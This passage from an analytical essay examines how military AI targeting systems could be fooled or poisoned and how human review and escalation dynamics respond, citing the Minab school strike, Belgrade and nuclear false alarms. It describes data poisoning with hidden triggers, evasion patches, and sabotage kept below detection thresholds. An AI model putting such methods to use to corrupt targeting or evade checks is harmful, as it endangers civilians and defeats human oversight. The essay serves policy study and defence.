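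Bresnick and Probasco illustrate the danger with a Chinese cargo ship that US forces nearly boarded, but the example is weaker than their argument. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* attributes the false report to a chatbot's invention, not to planted data. The argument is strongest for systems in which an open source can by itself push a site up the target list. If a post can only prompt someone to take a new satellite image, an enemy who plants it wastes some satellite time but doesn't create a target. Extra sources can also expose a lie, as the missing satellite records did with the false warships.

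False inputs may cause damage beyond the military that the attacker meant to fool. Bresnick and Probasco warn of economic losses and harm to civilians. Other ships also display AIS messages on their electronic charts, so a false warship meant for an enemy's targeting system could appear on a tanker's screen.

### Evasion and poisoning compared

Poisoning changes the logic a model learns from its data, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) notes, while evasion exploits logic the model already has. The two attacks therefore differ in what they require and how long they last. Spoofing resembles evasion in most of these respects.

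| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The scene that the sensor records; a copy of the model helps | The training data, or someone who supplies it |
| When the attacker acts | At the time of use | Before training, perhaps years earlier |
| How long it lasts | While the disguise is in place and the model still misreads it | Until the owner retrains on clean data |
| What may expose it | Another sensor, or a person who looks at the image | Inspection of the data, or use of the trigger |

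Far more attackers can attempt evasion than data poisoning, because anyone whose vehicles appear in front of an enemy camera can try it. But a person who looks at the image can usually see a patch, and an army that captures a patterned vehicle can study the pattern. Poisoned data may go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary examples, at least until the attacker uses the trigger.

How quickly a victim recovers depends mostly on how quickly it notices the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that software updates take hours and retraining personnel takes weeks, but that discovering an attack can take any length of time and depends partly on luck. Disguises that hide targets will usually take the longest to discover, as missed targets generally do.

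Zhang and colleagues also argue that an adversarial attack works only once if the victim discovers it, since engineers can easily train the model on that example. Their radar test showed that this is true of a particular pattern, but an enemy can then paint a different one, although it may need a copy of the new model to know whether that pattern will work. By contrast, a poisoner who loses a backdoor has to get false data into the training set again and wait for the next model.

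## How a corrupted output can lead to a wrong strike

An enemy who makes a targeting model err changes only what appears on a screen. A launcher hidden from the model stays safe only if no other sensor finds it, and a false target does no harm until people approve it and someone fires at it.

It is uncertain how often people would catch such errors. Psychologists have tested how people use unreliable automated advice, but mostly in simulators and with civilians. Investigators have studied strikes that went wrong because of bad data, but no public investigation has traced a wrong strike to tampering with a targeting model.

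### Six aims

In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, lists six military reasons for attacking an AI system. The list is theoretical, and his examples are imagined.

| Aim | Kwik's example | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hide forces | Patches on uniforms make soldiers invisible to an autonomous tank | Missed target |
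| Make forces look protected | Patterned sunglasses make the tank classify soldiers as Red Cross staff | Missed target, under a false label |
| Cause friendly fire | A poisoned model labels its own side's tanks as the enemy's | False target |
| Turn fire on civilians | Sentry guns mistake villagers' turtle figurines for rifles | False target |
| Fake the presence of civilians | A surveillance system reports dozens of civilians around a military site | False civilians, so a real target is spared |
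| Destroy trust in the system | The owner withdraws its weapons after inexplicable errors | Any error that people notice |

Human approval protects only against false targets, because a commander can refuse to strike a fuel truck that the model mislabels as a launcher but never considers a launcher that the model missed. When an enemy fakes the presence of civilians, human review may help the enemy. Commanders have to weigh expected civilian deaths against the military gain, so if the output falsely shows 40 civilians around a depot, a conscientious commander will probably call off the strike.

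Kwik argues that an army could gain by directing its enemy's fire at civilians, because such killings damage the enemy's legitimacy, especially if an occupier's own weapons seem to have malfunctioned. In his story, the occupier retires all its sentry guns. That reaction has some experimental support. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had done better than the human forecasters.

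An attacker can't easily pursue all six aims with the same tool. An attacker who wants to hide forces needs the other side to keep trusting its model, but destroying that trust requires errors that everybody notices.

### A false target in review

A targeting model might mark a fuel truck as a launcher. If the image is sharp, the analyst will probably see the mistake. But from high above, the truck may look like little more than a long dark rectangle, and an analyst who has already read the label "launcher" is likely to see a launcher. Once the analyst accepts the label, the software creates a target record with coordinates, a type and a priority.

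Weapons planners, lawyers and commanders then work largely from that record. They assume the launcher it lists exists, and check whether the proposed weapon suits it and whether a hospital stands nearby. If four reviewers each caught half of all false targets and worked independently, about 6 percent would get through. If all four consulted the same wrong record, the last three would catch almost nothing that the first had missed, and about half would get through.

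A case from Syria shows how much people can infer from a detection. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, describes the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

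Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. According to the book, the model correctly detected a vehicle, and people decided during the raid that it was a threat. An enemy who wanted to cause such a strike might only need to draw attention to a vehicle at the wrong moment.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

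### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for evidence themselves. It produces errors of omission, when people miss something because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence. In targeting, these correspond to missed and false targets.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested how people respond to a computer aid's errors in a simulated flight task. Students monitored gauges, and some also had a computer that prompted them when something needed attention. The computer was usually right, but students who had it responded correctly to 59 percent of the events it missed, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though their training and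 the accurate gauges contradicted it.

Experienced professionals make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put airline pilots in a simulator and gave them a false engine fire warning that the other instruments did not support. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. Some later remembered seeing supporting signs that had never appeared, so interviews used to reconstruct a wrong strike may be unreliable. Telling pilots they would have to account for their decisions made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

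Of these experiments, the one by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) comes closest to using a targeting system. Participants identified the most dangerous enemy units and chose friendly units to attack them, with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. Some versions of the aid only organised the information, while others recommended what to do. When the more reliable aid was wrong, users' accuracy suffered more if it had given recommendations than if it had only organised the information. Maven now both organises information and recommends actions. If the result carries over, a planted error becomes more dangerous as the model becomes more reliable, because users have had less reason to doubt the model.

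Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after hearing from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Training may therefore help, but a short course could leave soldiers with just enough knowledge to trust AI too much. The participants were ordinary citizens with nothing at stake, so soldiers may respond differently.

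None of these experiments tested analysts on a real targeting system against an enemy who was trying to fool them. They show that people miss errors they could have caught, but they don't show how often analysts using Maven would catch errors.

### Seventy-two seconds

An example with invented error rates shows how much the catch rate matters. It assumes the US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour and a staff of 20, about the number in the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting exercises. The staff have 20 × 3,600 = 72,000 seconds of working time an hour, so if one person reviews each recommendation, they have 72 seconds for it, with no breaks.

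If a system makes 1,000 recommendations an hour, an enemy corrupts a share c of them, and reviewers catch a share d of the corrupted ones, then 1,000 × c × (1 − d) corrupted recommendations pass review each hour.

| Share corrupted | False targets an hour | Pass if reviewers catch 50% | Pass if they catch 90% | Pass if they catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
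| 5% | 50 | 25 | 5 | 0.5 |

If 1 percent of outputs were corrupted and reviewers caught 90 percent of those, 24 false targets would pass in a day. Most would never be hit, since even on the first day of the Iran war US forces struck only about 1,000 targets. If they had chosen at random from a list like this one, about one of those strikes would have hit a planted target, or about five if reviewers had caught only half. An attacker can make a strike more likely by making the false target look urgent, since the software ranks targets by importance.

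The catch rate also depends on how much time reviewers have. If the 20 reviewers try to review everything the software recommends, they have 72 seconds for each target. If a proper check against fresh images and other sources takes ten minutes, they could check only 120 targets an hour, or 12 percent of the recommendations. An army can avoid this problem by checking only the targets it is about to strike. At the first-day rate of 42 strikes an hour, 20 reviewers would have nearly half an hour for each.

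In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile, although nobody had tampered with the system. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, which proved too little time to catch the error.

### The Belgrade embassy

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They killed three Chinese journalists and wounded more than 20 people. The bombs worked properly and hit the coordinates the crew had received.

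The United States explained the error to China that June, and George Tenet, the director of the CIA, testified about it in July. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. A CIA officer had its street address but not its coordinates, so he estimated its position from the numbering of buildings on nearby streets. Soldiers use such methods to navigate on land, but they are far too imprecise for aiming bombs.

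Reviewers then checked the site against several military and intelligence databases. The embassy had moved in 1996, but none of the databases showed it at its new address, so checking more of them could not expose the error. One intelligence officer suspected that the building was the wrong one and raised his doubts with colleagues, though he didn't know that it was an embassy. He failed to get it off the target list.

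China called the explanation unconvincing. In October 1999, Britain's Observer and Denmark's Politiken reported that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. The American and British governments denied this. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others in 2000. The official account of the mapping error is detailed and plausible, but it comes from the government responsible, and outsiders have not been able to examine all the evidence.

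The Belgrade strike did not involve AI, but it shows that one wrong position can pass through an entire review, and that someone's doubts help only if that person can stop the strike.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Middle East Eye puts the toll at 175 or more.

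The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October, when officials said it was still under way. Sources told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months. Most public detail therefore comes from unnamed officials who described the findings to Bloomberg, and from other outlets that repeated Bloomberg's reports.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. According to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* in The New Indian Express, satellite images showed changes at the site going back almost a decade, with walls, separate entrances and a playground visible years before the attack. An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch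 of Iran's armed forces. The New York Times reported that officers at US Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

Time pressure and staff cuts made matters worse. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* cites officials as saying that the order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets, and that the military had cut its civilian-protection staff.

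The role of AI is the most disputed part of the case. Officials said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since people may have relied on the software for a check it was never meant to perform. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir later built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed.

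If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, like those the students made when they stopped watching their gauges. It would not mean that a targeting model had misidentified the school. Public reporting doesn't establish that an AI system chose the site, and nobody has produced evidence of tampering. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, a legal standard that a later section explains.

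The AI evaluation company Vals later tested whether current models would recognise the school. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, researchers gave models satellite photographs from 2024 and 2025, which showed the wall between the school and the compound, and asked them to identify military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of trials when told the images were real, more often than any other model. This figure may overstate how often the model mistook the school for a military building, because the request implied that there were targets to find and a loosely drawn box that covered the school counted as marking it. The test also does not show which model, if any, contributed to the strike. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a general-purpose model shown the same pictures would have caught the mistake.

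An enemy with access to the targeting database could have created the same error by relabelling a school as a barracks. The accidental error lasted for years, even though a correction existed elsewhere in the same intelligence system and the evidence was visible from space. A planted label might last as long if it matched the site's history and nobody had a reason to recheck it.

### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

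In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there. According to Manson's reporting, it arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts, and the table adds deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
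| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

More frequent bombing accounts for most of the increase. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for only 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The change in the share of harmful strikes rests on small numbers. About nine of the 64 strikes in the earlier period, or one in seven, were harmful, and four or five more would have roughly closed the gap.

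The comparison doesn't show that AI caused either change, because it covers two periods in a single country and other things also changed between them. The Intercept (2020) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi acknowledges such factors and notes that the number of strikes Maven assisted remains classified.

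The totals show little about causes, as one strike from the later period illustrates. On 1 April 2018, an American drone killed Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter in a pickup truck. According to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), a task force watched live footage of the passengers and mistook the woman and child for an adult man. The military's inquiry found that the team had followed standard procedures. Both deaths came after Maven's arrival, but in The Intercept's account people misread the footage.

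Even the number of deaths is in dispute. U.S. Africa Command's *Somalia*, an official casualty report, covers 91 strikes in Somalia and Libya between February 2019 and March 2020. The command received allegations about 27 incidents, closed 20 of them and substantiated one. It says it can use intelligence unavailable to the public. Airwars counts deaths that the command does not accept, so the two would disagree about the trend even if they agreed on Maven's role.

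Palantir responded to the analysis by calling Maven's technology critical to deterrence and protecting civilians, but its published reply did not address the Somali figures. Bot Mutiny notes that the article carried no response from the Pentagon. Shabibi also writes that there is no evidence AI reduced harm in Somalia. That is a fair criticism of claims about greater precision, though the same gaps in the data would make any reduction in harm hard to detect.

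A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and against similar targets. Only the Pentagon has the records needed. The study would have to count both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. Maven's purpose is to find more targets faster, so it could increase civilian deaths without making any single strike less accurate.

### One model used by many units

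Units that use the same model share its errors, which statisticians call correlated errors. Suppose 50 units are each looking for a launcher of the same type, and each has a 2 percent chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, an average of one unit will miss, and the chance that ten or more will miss is about 1 in 20 million. If all 50 use one corrupted targeting model and every launcher carries the trigger, all 50 can miss at once.

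Correlated errors matter more to an attacker than the average error rate. An army can usually cope with one missed launcher, because a neighbouring unit may find it. It has much less protection against 50 simultaneous misses on the morning of an attack. A second headquarters that runs the same image through the same model will get the same answer, which the staff may mistake for confirmation.

Maven's wide use makes this a practical concern. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary that cites Reuters, states that the system supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven contains many models and data sources, so one model did not necessarily examine every target. But a wrong record in a shared database can spread in the same way. Using models from different makers reduces the danger but may not remove it. None of the companies' models performed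 well in the Vals test, which suggests that separately built models can share a weakness.

Sharing a model also helps the defender. More users have a chance to notice something odd, and engineers who find the fault can replace the model for everyone. If units used 50 different models, the models would be harder to fool all at once but also harder to inspect and repair.

### Sabotage that looks like failure

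In Kwik's story, the occupier withdraws its guns because it thinks they have malfunctioned. Weeks pass before investigators learn that the enemy handed out the figurines. The story is fictional, but the delay is realistic, because complex systems leave investigators with little information. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that it can be difficult to reconstruct how such a system produced a particular recommendation.

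Sabotage is harder to detect when a system already makes frequent errors. According to Manson's book, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and sometimes less than 10 percent.

Sabotage can also stay hidden in an accurate model. Suppose a model normally mislabels 1 percent of vehicles and an attacker raises this to 1.1 percent. Reviewers checking 10,000 images would find about 110 errors instead of 100. Chance commonly moves the total by about 10 in either direction, so the increase would not stand out. Investigators would be more likely to detect the sabotage if they looked for what the errors had in common, such as the same marking on mislabeled vehicles, but they would first have to suspect a pattern.

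Investigators may also stop looking once they have an ordinary explanation. An old database entry and a hurried review seem enough to explain the strike at Minab. In a future strike, an enemy's edit to such an entry could look like the same neglect unless the database kept a reliable record of who changed the entry and when.

An attacker still faces several limits. A planted target has to look plausible in fresh images of a real place, and the other side has to choose it over other targets for a limited number of weapons. The attacker usually can't see which recommendations the other side has accepted, so it can't count on a strike at a particular time. A hidden launcher reveals its position when it fires, so soldiers or other sensors can then find it without the model.

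## Escalation between states and the nuclear case

Tampering with a targeting system could start an armed conflict between states in two ways. A corrupted output could lead one side to attack something the other feels bound to defend. Or a government that discovers the tampering could interpret it as the start of an attack and strike first.

Espionage or tampering against military AI targeting systems is not publicly known to have caused escalation between states, nuclear or otherwise. Evidence about the risk comes from hacking campaigns, nuclear false alarms that involved no machine learning, war games, and a 2026 incident in which an AI system made an error without any known tampering. Only scenarios cover the whole sequence from a corrupted targeting model to a war.

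### From an intruder to an early attack

Suppose two states, A and B, are close to war, and A finds B's hackers inside its targeting system. A can't tell whether they came to copy files or to disable the system once fighting starts. It begins to doubt that its weapons will work, so it may attack while it still can, or give local commanders and automatic systems more freedom to fire in case headquarters loses control. B sees these preparations and now has its own reason to attack sooner.

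The best-known account of A's confusion is *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a book by Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar who later advised the Biden White House on AI. The book builds on the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations that one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe. A reviewer for Lawfare reduces the argument to three claims. A state must break into the other side's networks in advance if it wants the option of a cyberattack. It must also break in if it wants the best possible defence. States therefore intrude wherever they can, yet treat intrusions into their own networks as threats.

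The claim about defence is the least obvious. Buchanan told Defense One that hacking is "really useful for defense as well as for offense" (Sebenius, 2017). His book describes how America's National Security Agency broke into the computers of Chinese hackers to learn whom they would attack next. If the hackers had noticed, they could hardly have known the purpose was defensive.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, a specialist on Chinese strategy, applies the idea to a crisis between the United States and China. It focuses on operational preparation of the environment, the military term for laying the groundwork for a later attack. This groundwork is hard to distinguish from espionage. The intruder's orders can also change, so A could judge correctly that B's hackers are only spying and be wrong a week later.

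American agencies had to judge the purpose of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American power, water and transport networks. In 2024 they concluded that its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage, since a water company holds few secrets worth stealing. *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, from the US Air Force's Air University, interprets the "Typhoon" campaigns as a way to hold civilian infrastructure at risk and so delay American forces in a crisis. China denies involvement. If an intruder broke into a targeting system, the choice of target would not reveal the purpose, because such a system is worth both spying on and disabling.

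The timing of a discovery could make a misreading more likely. Armies search their networks harder when they expect a war, so during a crisis they may well find an intruder who broke in two years earlier. If the logs don't show when the intruder arrived, the intrusion will look like a new move by the enemy.

The main objection is that states have discovered many intrusions and have hardly ever answered with force. The United States responded to Volt Typhoon with public warnings and by removing malware from infected routers, even though it believed the group was preparing an attack. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Erica and Shawn Lonergan attribute this restraint to the secrecy, technical difficulty and limited damage of cyber operations. Public opinion may also discourage retaliation. In a survey experiment published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that American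 adults were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack on the United States than for a conventional attack that did the same damage.

But the Lonergans make an exception that covers targeting systems. They think escalation becomes more plausible when a state believes hackers have affected its ability to fight. Almost all of the reassuring record comes from peacetime espionage, theft and disruption, so it gives little guidance about what would happen if an army found an intruder in its targeting software just before a war.

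Jason Healey and Robert Jervis offer a way to reconcile the two views in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020). They define stability as negative feedback, in which a push in one direction creates pressures that move the system back, and they argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the situation. Hacking can let rivals compete without shooting in calm times, but it may feed the fear of attack in an acute crisis. Some writers go further and claim that cyber operations can help calm a military crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) examines that claim and starts from the Pentagon's definition of a crisis, which may come "with little or no warning" and require faster decisions. A government in that position has little time for the forensic work needed to learn what an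 intruder was doing.

### Doubt about one's own weapons

If A does conclude that B has tampered with its targeting system, A might hold back. A general who isn't sure that the weapons will hit the right targets has a good reason not to start a war.

A small model shows when doubt favours attack and when it favours caution. Let peace be worth 1 to state A and war something less: v₀ if A strikes now, and v₁ if A waits and B attacks. If the chance of B attacking is p, waiting is worth (1 − p) + p·v₁. Striking now looks better only when

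p > (1 − v₀) / (1 − v₁)

| What A believes about its weapons | v₀ | v₁ | A strikes first if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| They work and will keep working | 0.6 | 0.5 | 80% |
| They work now, but B may soon disable them | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50% |
| B has probably disabled them already | 0.3 | 0.2 | 88% |

The values are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on them. A has more reason to attack early if it fears its weapons will fail later, and less if it fears they have already failed. A backdoor introduced through training data compromises the targeting system as much today as next week, so A gains nothing by hurrying. An intruder who can still change the system gives A more reason to hurry, but A could instead disconnect the system, restore a clean copy and go back to human analysts for a while, an option the model leaves out.

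Doubt could also affect who is allowed to fire. A state that distrusts its communications may let its forces act without orders, while one that distrusts its targeting model has reason to put people back in charge. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that let a small crew in a bunker launch its nuclear missiles if an attack had killed the leadership. Perimeter increased the risk of an accidental launch, but it also gave the leaders less reason to launch at the first warning, since they knew retaliation would follow anyway.

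The best experimental evidence comes from a war game about nuclear command, which Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). The 580 players worked in groups, each running an imaginary nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a group had a secret way into the rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable to hacking.

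Fear about their own vulnerability gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first, which supports the view that doubt leads to caution, or at least doesn't lead to panic. The fear did make players more inclined to delegate or automate the decision. Groups that could hack the enemy posed the greater danger, because overconfidence about what the hack would achieve encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

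Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay had predicted something similar in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017). A state that has secretly disabled its enemy's weapons can't reveal this without losing the advantage, because the enemy would repair them. The enemy therefore still believes it is strong and refuses to back down, while the state that disabled the weapons feels sure of winning. On this account, an undiscovered backdoor is more dangerous than a discovered one. It is also harder to study in a game, because the designers have to tell players about the vulnerability to measure their fear of it.

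North Korea may be the one real case of a state doubting its weapons because of sabotage. The New York Times reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile programme, whose Musudan missile failed in most of its 2016 tests. Neither government has confirmed the attacks, and several missile experts thought bad engineering explained the failures. North Korea reportedly searched for saboteurs, then moved to missiles with a different engine and kept testing. It did not attack anyone, but it was not fighting a war at the time and had time to wait.

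Harding (2025) and colleagues at CSIS ran three war games to test whether a cyberattack that killed Americans at home would push policymakers towards military retaliation, and found that such a crisis would probably bring dangerous confusion. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a CSIS tabletop exercise on a war over Taiwan, in which members of Congress chose responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. None of these games gave the players a corrupted targeting model. Hershkovitz lists war-gaming environments among the gaps in research on data poisoning, and recommends games that test how decision-makers behave when an AI system's output is plausible but unreliable.

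### The Chinese ship

A confrontation can also begin because a government believes a false output, without anyone discovering tampering. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) is the original account and relies on four anonymous sources.

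An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military. Aircraft were already in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials examined the intelligence more closely and called off the operation.

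CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The summary in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while most other accounts attribute it to the chatbot. A Pentagon official told The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations and is committed to verifying intelligence rigorously.

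No one alleged tampering. Bresnick and Probasco, who cite the incident in their warning about mixed data, add that the supposed nuclear parts were bound for Iran. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* connects it to an older fear among analysts that poor or corrupted data could cause a catastrophic miscalculation. These are arguments from analogy. The incident shows that one false AI-written report can put aircraft in the air, but not that an enemy could produce such a report on demand. The enemy would have to know which ship the analyst would ask about and how the chatbot would interpret the planted text.

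One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which is probably too strong. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of pressure, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China was humiliated and furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding at sea would have been riskier than an agreed inspection in port, especially if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been near. Still, the Yinhe case shows that intelligence services made this kind of mistake before chatbots existed, and that the two governments have managed one before.

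China's public reaction in 2026 was restrained. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, Chinese analysts treated the case as a reason for the two countries to work together on AI safety. Shen Yi of Fudan University said that AI's speed becomes a risk when it takes precedence over verification.

### Hitting nuclear forces by mistake

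A conventional strike could have nuclear consequences if it hit a nuclear weapon or the equipment that controls one. States use many of the same missiles, satellites, radars and command posts for conventional and nuclear war, a problem that James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, calls entanglement. China's DF-26 missile, for instance, can carry either kind of warhead. A targeting model that correctly identifies a DF-26 launcher from above cannot detect which warhead is inside.

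An error or a planted label could make this worse. If an American database listed a Chinese nuclear command post as an ordinary headquarters, planners might add it to a conventional target list without the extra review a nuclear site would receive. After a strike, China would see only that the United States had attacked its nuclear command. It might conclude that the United States was trying to disarm it, and that it had to use its remaining weapons or lose them.

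Official policy gives some support to this fear. Russia's published nuclear doctrine allows a nuclear response to an attack on sites that its nuclear forces need in order to retaliate. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review stated that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces, their command or their warning systems.

The war in Ukraine suggests that the threshold is higher in practice. Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia in May 2024, and a Ukrainian raid in June 2025 destroyed Russian strategic bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not use nuclear weapons after either attack. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to expect a nuclear first strike. Russia could see the same damage as preparation for a first strike if the United States had caused it.

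### False data in early warning

A nuclear early-warning system is meant to warn leaders of incoming missiles while they can still respond. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites detect the heat of its engines within about a minute of launch, and ground radars detect the missile or its warheads later, when they rise above the horizon. American officers use the term "dual phenomenology" for this confirmation by two sensors that rely on different physical effects. Sunlight that looks like a rocket plume to a satellite doesn't produce a radar echo like a warhead's, so one natural accident is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both.

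An example with invented rates shows the value of this rule. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and detects 99 percent of real attacks. If the sensors fail independently, both will give a false alarm on only one night in a million. Now suppose a shared fault, such as an error in a computer that handles both feeds, makes both sensors report an attack on one night in 50,000. The table gives the probability that an alarm is real, assuming that the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000 on an ordinary night and 1 in 100 on a night during a severe crisis.

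| What reports an attack | Ordinary night | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| Two sensors with a shared fault | 32% | 99.8% |

On an ordinary night, an officer should disbelieve an alarm from one sensor and can still doubt an alarm from two if the sensors share equipment. In a crisis, the officer has good reason to believe almost any alarm. An enemy that wanted to cause a launch with false data would therefore wait for a crisis, when the alarm would be most convincing. The crisis figures in the table would then be much too high, because they are calculated as if false alarms came at random.

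Requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more real attacks, about 2 percent instead of 1 percent at these rates. An attacker can also hide a launch by blinding only one of them.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence headquarters, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighters took off before officers contacted the satellite and radar stations and learned that none had detected a missile. This is the closest historical parallel to an intruder inserting false data, because the false data entered the system downstream of the sensors. The incident also shows a weakness in the safeguard of having two kinds of sensor, which gave protection only because officers checked with the stations instead of trusting the screens.

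Sensors can also mislead when they are working correctly. In January 1995 Russian radar operators tracked a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a submarine-launched missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. Norway had told Russia about the flight, but the message had not reached the radar crew. A missile launched from a submarine close to its target may arrive in only about ten minutes, which leaves very little time to check the warning against a second sensor. Either the satellites or the radar needed for that check may also be unavailable. Russia had no working early-warning satellites for much of 2015, and a mistaken strike on a radar would remove the other source of warning just when its owner had most reason to expect an attack.

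There is no public evidence that anyone has planted false data in a nuclear early-warning system, or that a nuclear state lets a machine-learning model decide whether to launch. Early-warning systems run on closed networks with dedicated sensors, so they don't take in the social media posts and commercial feeds that expose Maven to tampering. Tampering is more plausible through an AI tool that summarises warning data or other intelligence for leaders in a crisis. An analyst's false report that an enemy is preparing its missiles could make leaders more willing to believe the next alarm.

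### The 1983 alarm

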